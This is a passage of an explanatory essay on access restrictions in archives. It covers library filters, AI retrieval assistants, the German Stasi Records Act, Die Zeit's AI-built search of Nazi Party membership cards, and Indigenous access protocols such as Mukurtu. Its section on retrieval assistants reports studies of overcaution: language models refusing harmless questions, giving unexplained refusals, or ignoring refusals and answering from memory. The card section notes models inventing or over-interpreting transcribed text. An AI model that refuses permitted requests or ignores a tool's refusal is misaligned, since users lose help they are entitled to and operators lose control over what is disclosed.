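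The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025 without explanation (Publishers Weekly, *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County*, 2025). The ruling therefore stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi but does not bind courts elsewhere. Florida relied on it before the Eleventh Circuit to defend a law on removing school library books, and that case was still pending in late August 2026 (Jensen, *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*, 2026). In October a divided panel of the same court held in another case that Florida school board members must testify about why they removed particular books (Law360, *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says*). The reasons for a removal may therefore still matter outside the Fifth Circuit.

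### Filters inside a retrieval assistant

A classifier that screens passages for an assistant involves the same trade-off as the filters of 2002. It scores each passage by how likely it is to be harmful, and the software drops passages that score above a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. A modern classifier may have no list of blocked sites to disclose, but its developer can publish the threshold and the error rates for each topic, whereas the Kaiser researchers had to measure the filters' error rates from outside.

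In his dissent in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), Justice Souter compared internet filtering in libraries to buying an encyclopedia and then cutting out pages. Dropping a passage after the retriever has found it is closer to this, while leaving a document out of the index resembles not buying a book.

Language models that retrieve documents can overblock in a way that web filters did not, by refusing a harmless question because of the passages retrieved with it. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested this by mixing harmful passages into the search results. In one example, a question about how doctors evaluate chest pain came with two sound medical passages and one about a fake certificate for euthanasia. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom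 refused when all the passages were harmless, and refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew. These figures come from two small open models given deliberately contaminated results, so they show how the problem arises but not how common it is in current products.

Refusals can be rare with ordinary documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) had 11 models extract answers from retrieved text. Ten of them refused less than 5% of the time. Gemma-7B refused 22.2% of the time, mainly because it was bad at the task.

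More recent models also do well on easy tests, at least without retrieval. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions, but between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. As with the health sites, a model can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse many of the questions that look most like dangerous ones.

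Maskey and colleagues cut Llama's wrongful refusals to 4.3% by adjusting the model's internal activations as it answered. Their main results don't include a refusal rate for harmful questions, so it is hard to tell how much underblocking the change caused. They also tuned the method on part of the test set, which may make it look more effective than it is.

### Asking an assistant to reconsider

The remedy that decided the 2003 case depends on a notice and a person who can act on it. Some AI assistants have refused requests without explaining why. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that offered no reason, and 72% of them used the same apology and statement that the model couldn't assist. Newer models vary their refusals more and explain them more often, but it may still be unclear whether a refusal came from a classifier that reads the request, the model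 itself or a filter on the finished answer.

Asking again is the closest thing every user has to an unblocking request. It sometimes works, partly by chance, because the same model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. But nobody reviews the first refusal, and a successful second attempt doesn't help the next person with the same question. By contrast, a librarian who permanently unblocked a health site corrected the error for everyone at that library.

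An archive or library that runs its own assistant can do better by showing a notice when the software withholds a passage, unless the notice would itself reveal a secret. The software can also pass the request to a member of staff, who can correct the document's label. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) supports the use of clear notices. It tested a search tool that refused searches for questions its documents could not answer. Refusals that included an explanation cut invented answers by 84% for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often ignored them and answered from memory. The study did not test sensitive questions, but an operator who blocks only the search should expect some models to answer those from memory too.

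Unblocking on request also suits some kinds of material much better than others. Congress could let librarians lift a filter for any adult because adults were legally entitled to see most of what it blocked. The labourer's hospital note in the town archive is different because disclosure might hurt him rather than the person asking. Staff there need to consider his interests before answering, and will sometimes have to refuse.

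## German party and secret police files, and the AI search tool that opened one of them

A hospital note mainly concerns one patient, but a page from a secret police file may concern several people with conflicting interests: the target, a neighbour mentioned in conversation, and the informer who wrote the report. Since 1992 German archivists have released such pages under a law that entitles each of these people to a different version. They handled Nazi Party membership cards more conventionally, with closure periods and individual requests. In spring 2026 an American archive put its copies of the cards online, and a German newspaper used AI to make them searchable by name.

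### Who may see a Stasi file

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, spied on the country's people until 1989. Ordinary closure periods would have kept its files shut for the lifetimes of those who most needed to read them, so the German parliament, the Bundestag, waived most of these periods in the Stasi Records Act of December 1991. In other respects the Act is stricter than ordinary archive law. According to a Bundestag paper, it prohibits any use of the files that it does not expressly permit.

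What the law permits depends on who is asking. BStU's *Stasi Records Act* (2017), an English translation from the federal office that then ran the archive, divides the people in the files into four groups. "Persons concerned" are those on whom the Stasi deliberately gathered information. Employees include its officers and informers ("unofficial collaborators"). Beneficiaries are people it helped or shielded from prosecution, and third parties are any others about whom it collected information. Archivists have to assign these roles separately for each piece of information, according to why the Stasi recorded it, so the same person may be classed as an informer on one page and a victim on another.

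Suppose that in 1981 an informer with the alias "Falke" reported on a dinner party. Karin Brandt, an engineer the Stasi was watching, complained about the government at the party, and her neighbour Paul Huth mentioned his treatment for depression.

Brandt applies in writing and proves her identity, but she doesn't have to give a reason. The German Federal Archives, or Bundesarchiv, which now runs the Stasi archive, describes the next steps in *Information for Private Individuals*. The archive tells her within six months whether it has found anything, though she may wait much longer to read it. Staff gather the pages that mention her and black out information about other people, including Huth's name and illness, but they leave Falke's alias visible. Once she has seen the file, she can make a separate request for his real name, which the archive supplies if the records identify him beyond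 doubt. Under the Act, his wish to stay anonymous makes no difference unless he was under 18 when he informed on her.

Huth can apply too, but he has to explain why he thinks he appears in Brandt's file. His copy shows the passages about him and hides the ones about her.

Falke may read the personal file that the Stasi kept on him as an informer. To reread his own report on the dinner, he needs a legitimate reason, and the archive refuses if Brandt's or Huth's interest in secrecy outweighs that reason. He also pays €76.69, while the people he informed on see their files for free.

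A historian can use the files only if she is studying the Stasi or how power operated in East Germany. She may learn Falke's name unless his interests outweigh hers, but Brandt and Huth stay anonymous unless they consent in writing or have been dead for 30 years. The archive can shorten that period to ten years for some research. If nobody can establish when they died, it ends 110 years after their birth. University researchers who are bound to secrecy can sometimes see the names earlier if their project is impossible without them, but they may not take copies of those pages. The rules for publication are separate and narrower. Journalists work under much the same terms as historians.

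Employers get the least access. The Act allows checks only for listed positions, such as ministers, judges and senior civil servants, and only with the person's knowledge. The archive first sends a written statement about whether the person worked for the Stasi. It lets the employer inspect records only if the statement isn't enough, and hands them over only if inspection isn't enough either. The archive leaves some facts out of its reply, such as informing before the age of 18 or signing an agreement to inform but never providing any information. Under the Act's 2017 text, most of these checks were to end in December 2019, and a Bundestag bill sought to continue them.

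The dinner report therefore has at least five versions:

| Reader | Brandt's complaint | Huth's illness | Falke's real name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Visible | Redacted | On separate request |
| Huth | Redacted | Visible | On separate request |
| Falke | Only with a legitimate reason, weighed against Brandt's interest | Only with a legitimate reason, weighed against Huth's interest | Already known to him |
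| Historian | Visible without her name | Redacted, or visible without his name | Visible after the archive weighs his interests |
| Employer checking Falke | Normally withheld | Normally withheld | Learns that he was an informer |

The reader's purpose matters more here than in the international principles for archives. Brandt needs no reason because the file is about her, while the historian and the employer have to state a purpose and keep to it. Close relatives of a dead person also need a purpose. They can ask for access to clear his name or find out what happened to him, but not to settle a property dispute or trace their biological parents. Nobody may normally use what the Stasi learned by spying on Brandt against her.

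### Redacting by role

Archivists redact Stasi files according to a person's role, so they sometimes remove harmless-looking details that software searching for sensitive words would miss. The Bundesarchiv's *Why are Stasi files redacted?* gives the example of a public prosecutor whose file describes his conduct in court, his marriage, his two children and his love of sailing. Researchers can read about his work for the state. The archive accepts that his family and his sailing are not especially sensitive, but it redacts them because they have nothing to do with his office.

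This is also harder than permission trimming, which removes whole documents from a user's results. An assistant for the Stasi archive would have to redact the dinner report differently for each reader before the text reached the language model.

Even careful redaction protects Huth mainly from strangers. Brandt probably remembers who came to dinner and can guess whose name is under the black bar. An AI assistant could help a stranger guess too, by matching the redacted passage with other pages that describe the same evening. A developer who indexes all the files has to consider this risk, which archivists rarely have to think about when they prepare one file for one person.

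Preparing separate copies takes an enormous amount of work. By 2024 the archive had handled about 7.5 million requests, roughly 3.5 million of them from citizens seeking files for personal reasons, according to *Die Stasi-Überlieferung im Bundesarchiv* (2024).

The Act gives people in the files some ways to object. If Brandt disputes something the Stasi wrote about her, archivists add a note to the record and leave the original text unchanged. Before researchers see records about a politician or other public figure, the archive normally has to inform that person and consider any objection. If the archive and the person can't agree, the archive waits two weeks after announcing its decision before releasing anything. If the archive refuses a public authority's request, the authority can challenge the refusal in an administrative court.

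An earlier version of the law, translated in BStU's *Stasi Files Act*, provided that from January 1999 people the Stasi had spied on could ask to have their details made anonymous in the original records, with exceptions for research and evidence. Parliament amended that section in December 1998 and repealed it in 2002. Archivists now redact copies and keep the originals intact, so they can correct redaction mistakes and show more to later readers with broader access rights.

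### Ten million members and two sets of cards

Wilhelm Steinert was born in Schweinfurt on 14 January 1912 and joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1937 as member 5,899,925. *A Belated Reckoning* (Staas, 2026), an article in the weekly newspaper Die Zeit, describes how his grandson found these details on a membership card in April 2026. About 10.2 million Germans joined the party between 1925 and 1945, and it kept a card for each of them in both a central and a regional index. A card usually gives little more than a name, date and place of birth, address, occupation and date of joining, sometimes with a photograph.

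In April 1945 party officials sent both indexes to a paper mill in the north of Munich for pulping. Hanns Huber, who ran the mill, delayed the work, hid the cards under wastepaper and told the American army about them. The Americans kept them in Berlin until 1994, when they handed the originals to the German Federal Archives. Michael Hollmann, the president of the Federal Archives, writes in *Das Zeugnis der Quellen* that the United States microfilmed everything before the handover because many people feared that Germany would keep the records locked away or open them selectively.

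About 4.5 million central cards and 8.2 million regional cards survive. The political scientist Jürgen Falter, who has studied them for decades, puts the survival rates at 44% and 77%. A member is missing from the records only if both cards are gone. If the two losses were independent, about 13% of members (0.56 × 0.23) would be missing, which is close to Falter's estimate that the remaining cards cover about 90% of members. Hollmann puts the losses at more than 30%, which is consistent with Falter's estimate if Hollmann is counting cards and Falter is counting people.

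On Falter's estimate about a million members left no card at all, so a failed search doesn't clear anyone. How much it should reassure a family depends on what they believed beforehand. If they thought there was a 20% chance that a grandfather had been a member, the chance after finding no card is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

A family that was already 70% sure should still think it about 19% likely. Both figures would be higher if the search sometimes missed a card that exists.

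In Germany these records were open but hard to access. A person's card became available 100 years after birth or ten years after death, according to DW's *Were Grandma and Grandpa Nazis?* (2026). Applicants had to write to the Federal Archives, and private individuals could ask only about their own relatives. Even so, requests about individuals in the Nazi period rose from around 42,000 in 2021 to 75,000 in 2024, Staas reports.

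### From microfilm to a name search

The US National Archives began putting its copies online in late 2025, and in March 2026 so many people in Germany started using them that the website briefly went down. Anyone could now look at the cards free of charge, without registering or explaining their interest, but finding a particular card was harder. The blogger metaarchivist points out in *Provenance Without Context* that the American catalogue described rolls of microfilm, not the people on the cards. A user had to find the roll that covered the right part of the alphabet and then browse.

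Die Zeit's data team downloaded all the files and launched its own search page on 2 April. Two of its builders, Gregor Aisch and Andreas Loos, described the work in *One Name at a Time*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The team started with 5,442 PDF files of about 3,000 pages each, or some 16 million pages. It read the cards with several optical character recognition programs, which turn pictures of writing into text, and relied heavily on Gemini, Google's language model, which could also read the old German handwriting that many younger Germans can't. It then extracted names, dates, occupations and birthplaces into a standard form, dealt with people who appeared in both indexes and built the search.

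Loos had expected handwriting to be the hardest part, but the language models handled it, and cost and server capacity were bigger problems. The models sometimes invented text. They also interpreted what they read, for example by expanding "D." to "Düsseldorf". That helps a reader who searches for Düsseldorf, but if the clerk meant Dortmund, the index contains a false birthplace that looks as official as the rest of the card.

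The team corrected hundreds of records after readers emailed to report mistakes. Loos considers the text highly accurate, but he gives no error rate. If the software misread only one surname in a hundred, about 127,000 of the 12.7 million cards would have the wrong name. Readers are much more likely to report a wrong birthplace on a relative's card than a misspelt surname, because a search for the correct surname returns no result and leaves them nothing to report. Justice Stevens similarly noted that people using filtered library computers could not know what was missing.

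As a safeguard, search results link to the scan of the card, according to the blog metaarchivist, so readers can check the extracted text against the original. The blog still describes the index as a finding aid without an archivist. It applies the University of Virginia protocol, a set of rules for archives that let AI use their collections, and finds that the rules have little effect once the records are public.

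Arens (2026), in *Schluss mit Familienlegenden*, reports that Der Spiegel opened its search about a month after Die Zeit, and that the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Bild now have their own. Die Zeit later added personnel files from the SA and SS, the party's paramilitary organisations. Der Spiegel also made SS files searchable, with about 592,000 names, and linked to files from the Allies' postwar denazification programme. Hundreds of thousands of Der Spiegel readers have made millions of searches, and Die Zeit reports millions of visits. According to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *I feel betrayed by my father*, the scans are free, but Die Zeit's index requires a subscription, which starts with a four-week trial for €1.

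### Practical obscurity

None of this broke a restriction. The American archive had its own copies and worked under American law, and Die Zeit used files that were already public. Moritz Wein of the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on the victims of Nazi persecution, writes in *Zeugen aus Papier* that the cards had been harder to reach before but were never secret.

Practical obscurity had protected the people on the cards. The term comes from Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. The FBI compiled such records from police forces and courts around the country. Much of the information was public, and a determined reporter could have collected it by going from courthouse to courthouse. The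 Court still allowed the FBI to withhold the compiled record. Justice Stevens wrote that people have a privacy interest in the practical obscurity of scattered records, and that a single computerised summary would end that obscurity.

The AI index removed the practical obscurity of the Nazi cards. A search that had required a letter and a wait, or a trip to a microfilm reader in the United States, now took seconds. People could look up neighbours, teachers and politicians as easily as their own grandparents. They could also search by place. Falter notes that a researcher can now find all the party members from one town or one district of Berlin, which would have been far too laborious on paper.

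Medico had a stronger case for obscurity than most people on the cards, because he was alive and almost all of them are dead. By March 2026 the 100-year period had ended for everyone born before March 1926, and the ten-year rule had opened the cards of younger members who died before March 2016. German closure periods still covered only the youngest members who had lived to their late eighties or beyond. DW expects the Federal Archives to put its own files online in 2028, when the last of these periods have ended. The Americans therefore put the cards of a small group of very old people, living or recently dead, online about two years before the German periods end.

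But a closure period tied to the dead member does not protect his living descendants. The historian Götz Aly says in KNA's *Historiker Aly* (2026) that respected media have looked for Nazi ancestors of politicians from the far-right party AfD, and that people have tried three times to enlist him in such searches. He refuses, arguing that politicians aren't responsible for their ancestors, even if they belong to the AfD. Under the old procedure, a journalist could not simply have asked for the card of a politician's grandfather as a private individual, but nobody needs to make a request to use the new index.

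A developer who indexes open records therefore needs to check more than whether they are restricted. The American archive published images, and Die Zeit attached names to them. Either decision is easy to defend, but the combination changed what strangers could learn. A developer can at least ask what people will be able to find that they couldn't realistically find before, and who might suffer from it. The answer is mostly reassuring for the party cards, but it might not be for a century of open divorce files in a county courthouse.

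### What people found

Many families had never asked about their relatives' past, or had accepted a comforting answer. DW cites a study in which more than two-thirds of Germans believed their ancestors had not been Nazi perpetrators, and more than 30% thought their ancestors had helped possible victims. Margrit Braig-Kienzle, 77, discovered that her father had joined the party at 21, although the family had always described him as politically unreliable. She told the family history magazine that she felt betrayed because he had talked about the period as if he had been a victim. Most former members are dead and can no longer explain themselves, but their children and grandchildren can at least stop repeating a false story.

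The index has also helped historians. Martin Clemens Winter studies HASAG, a Leipzig arms company that used forced labour and whose own archive is lost. Survivors of its camps often knew their tormentors' names only by sound. By searching the cards, Winter identified several of these men for the first time, some with a photograph, and he has found cards for more than 60 people connected with the company, as he explains in the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *New Approaches to the Nazi Past*. This is probably the best argument for the index, since no one could have requested these cards by name without knowing the names.

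Wein is more cautious. He wants research into how neo-Nazis use the cards and whether people who search for party members will also take an interest in the people the party persecuted. Pfaff (2026) reports in *NSDAP-Mitgliedskarteien* that the historian Johannes Spohr, who helps families with such searches, has warned that the right may exploit the records.

### How to misread a card

The simplest mistake is to find the wrong person. Die Zeit's search box shows "Karl Schmidt" as an example, a name many Germans had. According to Aisch, a name and birthplace aren't enough to identify someone with certainty, but adding the date of birth makes a match very likely. Many families don't know a great-uncle's date of birth, and those who know the least about him are the most likely to pick the wrong card.

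Even the right card can mislead. Falter told Seeler (2026), in *Es gab keinen Zwang, in die NSDAP einzutreten*, an interview for Der Spiegel, that everyone who joined between the election of March 1933 and the end of April, when the party stopped taking members, got 1 May 1933 as their official joining date. Officials were still working through those applications in 1936. The application date is more informative, but many cards don't have it.

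Membership cards leave out much about how and why people joined the Nazi Party, so two of Falter's own relatives look much the same on a list of members. His uncle Willi joined on his eighteenth birthday and never told the family. He may have believed in the party, followed his classmates or wanted to improve his chances of becoming a teacher, but he died in the war before anyone could ask. Falter's grandfather was a known opponent of the Nazis who lost his teaching post for a time in 1933. He joined in 1940, after the mayor had twice threatened him with dismissal.

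Context can also count against the person on the card. Many Germans later claimed that a teacher or youth leader had enrolled them without their knowledge. Falter rejects this because applicants had to sign a form in person. Hollmann writes that no archival source has confirmed a case of collective enrolment. Members could be under heavy pressure to join, but they knew they were joining.

Die Zeit published articles on these questions alongside the search. They explain the waves of new members, including the rush of 1933 and the party's reopening in 1937, and why someone who joined before 1933 was more likely to be a true believer. The other newspapers added similar analysis. This answers part of metaarchivist's complaint that the index came without interpretation, though readers can still view a card without reading the articles.

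The newspapers' tools return cards, and readers draw their own conclusions. A retrieval assistant with the same index would be more likely to write the conclusion itself. If a user asks whether Karl Schmidt of Hamburg was a Nazi, the assistant should list the possible matches, ask for a date of birth and explain what the date of joining can and can't show. If it finds nothing, it should say that some cards are missing. A confident one-sentence answer would repeat every mistake described above, and the user would be less likely to notice.

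Falter welcomes the interest the online search has created but thinks people have to be told to consider the circumstances. Readers of Der Spiegel have written in to warn against publicly shaming former members. Falter replies that membership is a stain in any case, because even opportunists helped to legitimise the party.

### The Federal Archives' view

Hollmann welcomes the attention, even though the newspaper did in weeks what the Federal Archives had not done in three decades. He writes that enquirers since 1994 have found that confirming a man's membership does not show whether he was a convinced Nazi or an opportunist, or whether he only paid his dues or took part in crimes. Anyone serious about answering those questions has to go on to other files. Requests to the Federal Archives have jumped since April, which suggests that the newspapers' tools have sent people to the archivists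 instead of replacing them.

In *Das kollektive Gedächtnis im digitalen Zeitalter*, a statement to parliament, Hollmann (2026) also explains why the archive didn't build the search itself. He puts requests about the Nazi period at around 80,000 a year. He says people now expect archives to index millions of personal details and put them online, but the Federal Archives cannot do this with its present staff, equipment, legal conditions and security requirements. Its systems help historians find files on a subject, but relatives looking for one person almost always need to visit or commission a search.

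Hollmann wants to change that for the Nazi period and others. He proposes a central register of people that would let the archive's software distinguish between people with the same name, such as Karl Schmidt, across different collections. The register is part of a set of improvements to personal searches that he expects to cost about €2 million by 2030. He warns that the archive may have to give up such plans if its budget doesn't grow.

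## Indigenous communities that set their own access rules

Many Indigenous communities have their own rules about who may hear a song, look at a photograph or read an account of a ceremony. Missionaries, anthropologists and officials recorded much of this material and left it to archives, which often opened it to everyone.

### Why a community restricts a record

In *Does Information Really Want to be Free?*, Christen (2012) describes visiting the National Archives in Darwin with Warumungu people from Tennant Creek, in central Australia. The visitors were delighted to find pictures of their relatives but upset by how the archive presented them. The catalogue didn't warn that people in the photographs had died, and it showed sacred sites without mentioning the ancestors who had cared for them. According to the US National Endowment for the Humanities, the Warumungu generally did not display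 pictures of dead relatives. Under this practice, a photograph is put away when someone in it dies, whereas archivists often open a person's file some years after their death.

Other restrictions depend on who is asking. Some material is only for men or only for women. *Access Policies for Native American Archival Materials in the National Anthropological Archives* (Marsh, Leopold and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Smithsonian Institution's definition of sensitive content, which includes material that belongs to particular clans or societies, or that requires "an appropriate level of knowledge to view and understand". Initiation is one way to gain that knowledge. Other songs and stories are restricted only at certain times of year, and a fixed closure period doesn't suit these or any of the other rules described here.

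Christen explains that in many Indigenous communities people pass on knowledge through relationships that carry obligations on both sides. Someone who receives a song may have to look after it and teach it properly. She adds that knowledge can be lost if nobody uses it, so communities aim to pass it to the right people in the right way, which total secrecy would prevent.

These rules often have no legal force. One reason is that copyright expires and protects authors and publishers, not the people they describe. The First Archivist Circle's *Protocols for Native American Archival Materials* (2007), a set of guidelines for libraries and archives, cite the Australian lawyer Terri Janke on this point. For example, a missionary who wrote down a ceremony in 1900 owned the text, and today anyone may copy it. A 1990 US law lets tribes reclaim human remains and sacred objects from museums, but it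 does not mention archival records.

If a community's rule binds outsiders, the obligation is usually moral. Mathiesen (2012), in *A Defense of Native Americans' Rights over Their Traditional Cultural Expressions*, defines a moral right as one that others must respect whether or not the law recognises it. American archivists argued for more than a decade about whether Native communities have such a right over records in other people's archives.

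### How Mukurtu decides what a person sees

In 2007 Christen, Craig Dietrich and members of the Warumungu community built a digital archive for the community's own use. According to Mukurtu's *Our Mission*, the elder Michael Jampin Jones named it after the dilly bag, a safe place for keeping sacred things. Users entered details such as their family and the country, or ancestral land, they had ties to, and the software showed them items with matching tags. Christen gives the example of a woman from the Jones family with ties to Patta and Parrta country, who could open only content tagged with those affiliations.

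Other communities wanted something similar but had different rules. The Squamish Nation in Canada needed rules that reflected its clans and families, while the Maasai in Kenya wanted to separate material for sale from material for their own use. In December 2010, Christen's team released Mukurtu as free software that any community could adapt.

Each item now needs at least one community, one cultural protocol and one category, according to CIMCC's *Mukurtu Community Guide* (2018), from a Native American museum in California. The community is a group of users. The category describes the subject and helps people browse. The cultural protocol controls access, and a worksheet from the Sustainable Heritage Network explains its two settings. Anyone who can use the site can open an item under an "open" protocol, while a "strict" one admits only members whom the community has chosen. An item can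 have several protocols, and a user then has to satisfy them all:

user u can open item i only if P(i) ⊆ M(u)

Here P(i) is the set of strict protocols on the item, and M(u) is the set of strict protocols that include the user as a member.

Take an invented site with two users, Ruth, who is an elder, and Daniel, her daughter's son:

| Item | Protocols | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a school sports day | Open | Visible | Visible |
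| Recording of a women's song | Women Only and Elders Only | Visible | Hidden |
| Film of a men's ceremony | Men Only | Hidden | Visible |
| Letters from Daniel's father's family | That family only | Hidden | Visible |

Daniel's mother could not hear the song either, because she is not yet an elder. Ruth's age and standing allow her to hear the song, but they don't give her access to the film. Seniority works differently here than in many offices, where a manager can see everything the staff can see.

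The community can change these settings at any time. If a man in the sports-day photographs dies, an administrator can move them to a strict protocol without altering the pictures, and move them back when the family is ready.

### Labels that make a request

Mukurtu works only for copies that a community controls. For the many recordings already in museums and universities or on other people's websites, Christen and her colleagues developed Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels, short notices that communities use to tell outsiders about their rules. Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation, provides the labels through an online hub where communities choose and reword them. The labels can go on a web page, a dataset or a single item in a collection.

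In the standard wording of its *TK Secret / Sacred (TK SS)* label, Local Contexts says the material "was never free, public, or available for everyone" and asks readers to think about whether they should be using it. In its label for men's material, people from outside the community who have come across the material are similarly "requested" not to download, copy or remix it without permission.

A community can use a label without owning the copyright, as a contributor to the forum thread *TK labels & CC licenses* points out. A Creative Commons licence, by contrast, has to come from the copyright holder. A label is a request and can't stop anyone from using the material. But when anyone may legally copy a recording, a request is often all a community can attach, and it at least makes readers aware of the rule.

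### The Protocols and their endorsement

Nineteen archivists, librarians, curators, historians and anthropologists met in Flagstaff, Arizona, in April 2006 to write guidelines for institutions that hold Native American records. The group, which called itself the First Archivist Circle, included representatives of fifteen Native American, First Nation and Aboriginal communities. Its Protocols, dated April 2007, say that communities have "primary rights" over culturally sensitive material affiliated with them. The group wanted archivists to consult communities, restrict sensitive items when communities ask, and sometimes return them. It also said that some items, such as a photograph of a sacred ceremony, should perhaps not be preserved forever.

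The group took one of its examples from the Cline Library, where it met. Under a 1991 agreement with the Hopi Tribe, the library would not reproduce sensitive ceremonial images or put them online without written permission from the Hopi Cultural Preservation Office. Visitors could still see the images in the building.

The Society of American Archivists received the Protocols in August 2007 and asked its members for comments that November. In an open letter on the Museum Anthropology Blog (2007), an archivist and a curator from a regional museum urged the society to endorse them. In February 2008 its council declined to endorse the text "as written" but called for further discussion (Society of American Archivists, 2008). It declined again in 2012. Mathiesen recounts that in 1996 the Australian archivists' professional society had endorsed the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander protocols,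 which inspired the American ones, only a year after they appeared.

The council of the Society of American Archivists endorsed the Protocols on 13 August 2018, and members of the society's Native American archives section cheered at the news, Perspectives on History (2018) reported. In *SAA Council Endorsement of Protocols for Native American Archival Materials* (2018), the council apologised for the delay and wrote that many early criticisms had used "the language of cultural insensitivity and white supremacy". The society's current ethics code repeats the Protocols' warning about "irreparable harm", and in August 2025 the society approved the *Principles in Indigenous Archival Repatriation (PINAR)* (2025), which treat the return of records as a core responsibility.

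### Equal access and how the material was taken

The council's apology addressed the tone of the criticisms, but some of them had substance. In 2009 the archivist John Bolcer objected to giving communities "sweeping power to control what is studied and written about" them, which he thought incompatible with equitable access. The Society of American Archivists' *Comment Sought on Native American Protocols Document* (2007) had noted that communities could close collections that donors had left open and researchers had used for decades. Other critics feared that every group would demand the same power. Sorting readers by age and family, as Mukurtu does, also conflicts with the Library Bill of Rights' guidance for public libraries.

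Mathiesen replies with the history of the records. H. R. Voth, a missionary, lived among the Hopi from 1893 to 1903. Don Talayesva, then a Hopi boy, remembered Voth forcing his way into the kiva, a ceremonial chamber, during ceremonies and writing down everything he saw. When people tried to put him out, he kicked them, and they feared the authorities would jail them if they touched him. Libraries still hold Voth's descriptions and photographs. In 1912, federal officials let William Shelton of the Tulalip Tribes carve a traditional pole only if he shared its stories for publication.

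Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1918 that ideas become "free as the air to common use" after voluntary communication to others. Christen argues that people who quote him in favour of openness tend to forget that condition.

This reply is convincing for Voth's notes, because an archive has a weak claim to give everyone equal access to what someone took by force. It is less convincing for a song that a singer freely recorded for strangers, so Mathiesen also argues from privacy. Archivists already close files to protect individuals, and she thinks groups can have a similar claim to keep some things among their members. She doesn't think this gives every group the same right, because Native American communities have a particular history of suppression and appropriation. That history justifies different treatment, but it doesn't determine which records a community may close. A historian may need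 a record that embarrasses a tribal government as well as one that describes a ceremony, and the two shouldn't get the same protection.

The Smithsonian's National Anthropological Archives offers a workable compromise. Its collections are generally open. Marsh and colleagues report that, under guidance adopted in 2019, it will usually restrict culturally sensitive material when the source community asks. Researchers can request access to this material, and staff consider each request separately. Under the Smithsonian's digital policy, its archives are also supposed to take material offline at a community's request.

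### What happens to a label in an index

Indigenous organisations are now making similar arguments to AI developers. *IKTRACE* (2026) applies the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance drew up in 2019, to AI. It also mentions the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining and in one case demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, writing with Pine (2026), warn that people marketing AI tools for language revival are ignoring core principles of Indigenous data ownership and not telling communities enough about the risks.

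A developer can break a community's rule unintentionally, because splitting a document can separate its text from a label, just as it can from a closure notice. For example, the town archive might hold a 3,000-word report on the burial ground by the river, which the community has labelled Secret/Sacred. Software that splits the report into 200-word passages produces 15 of them. If the label is in the catalogue entry and the software indexes only the report, all 15 passages lose the label. If the label is on the report's first page, 14 passages lose it.

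According to UBC Arts, Mukurtu has a feature that keeps an item's metadata intact when a community exports the item to another platform. A developer on that platform could then copy the item's label to every passage. In January 2026, Local Contexts announced in its *News and Resources* a standard for recording the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data. The standard may encourage more developers to copy labels this way.

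Even when a label survives, it is a request to a person, and software has to turn it into an action. If the archive blocks every labelled passage, it may hide material that the community wanted people to read with care. If it prints the label below the answer, visitors read the secret material before they see the request. If the community is happy for strangers to know that the burial-ground report exists, the assistant could show the catalogue entry, the label and a contact in the community, without giving the model the report's text.

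Seasonal material is harder to handle because the "specific seasonal changes and conditions" that Local Contexts refers to may not fall on the same date every year. A member of the community might have to open and close the item by hand.

### Summaries that break a rule

An assistant can also break an access rule by paraphrasing a document. Rules about sacred knowledge cover the knowledge itself, whereas copyright mainly protects an author's wording, so a paraphrase may raise no copyright problem. If only initiated men may know what happens in a ceremony, a summary reveals it just as a quotation would.

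Under the Hopi agreement, visitors could look at the images in the library, but the library could not copy them for the internet. An online assistant that describes a ceremonial photograph in detail, including the masks, the dancers' positions and the objects they hold, gives internet users much of the information that the agreement limited to library visitors.

An assistant can also reveal restricted information by combining sources. An author may leave out the location of a burial ground at the community's request. But if an old survey gives the site's distance from a named bridge and a newspaper names the nearest farm, the assistant can work out the location and include it in its summary.

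Saved answers need protocols too. If Ruth asks about the women's song and the software stores the reply to save time, Daniel may receive it when he asks the same question. The software should therefore give each answer every protocol attached to its sources:

P(answer) = P(i₁) ∪ P(i₂) ∪ … ∪ P(iₙ)

This rule prevents the wrong person from opening a saved answer, but it doesn't detect when a summary of unrestricted sources reveals something sacred. Developers from outside the community often won't recognise such a breach, so they need people from the community to test the system. These testers would have to be entitled to see the material. For example, women would check answers about women's songs. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in Hawai‘i to design tools for auditing AI.

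### Who speaks for the community

In January 2008, soon after Mukurtu's launch, users of the technology forum Slashdot debated the Warumungu archive. One who had worked with Aboriginal people in the 1990s wrote that elders naturally supported such rules, but asked whether the younger generation were "not to be allowed to dissent". Christen replies that nobody objects when individuals choose who sees their posts on a social network, and that Mukurtu lets communities change their rules. Her reply shows that the software doesn't freeze a culture, but it answers the concern about young dissenters less well, because in the team's design notes a "tribal administrator" sets the protocols.

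Under the Protocols, archivists should contact the office of the tribal chair and, as a courtesy, the community's own archive or cultural centre. Communities should make public who may speak for them. If a community doesn't respond to a good-faith request for consultation, the archive may provide access as it sees fit. Some collections concern more than one community, and the First Archivist Circle expected that building trust would usually take years.

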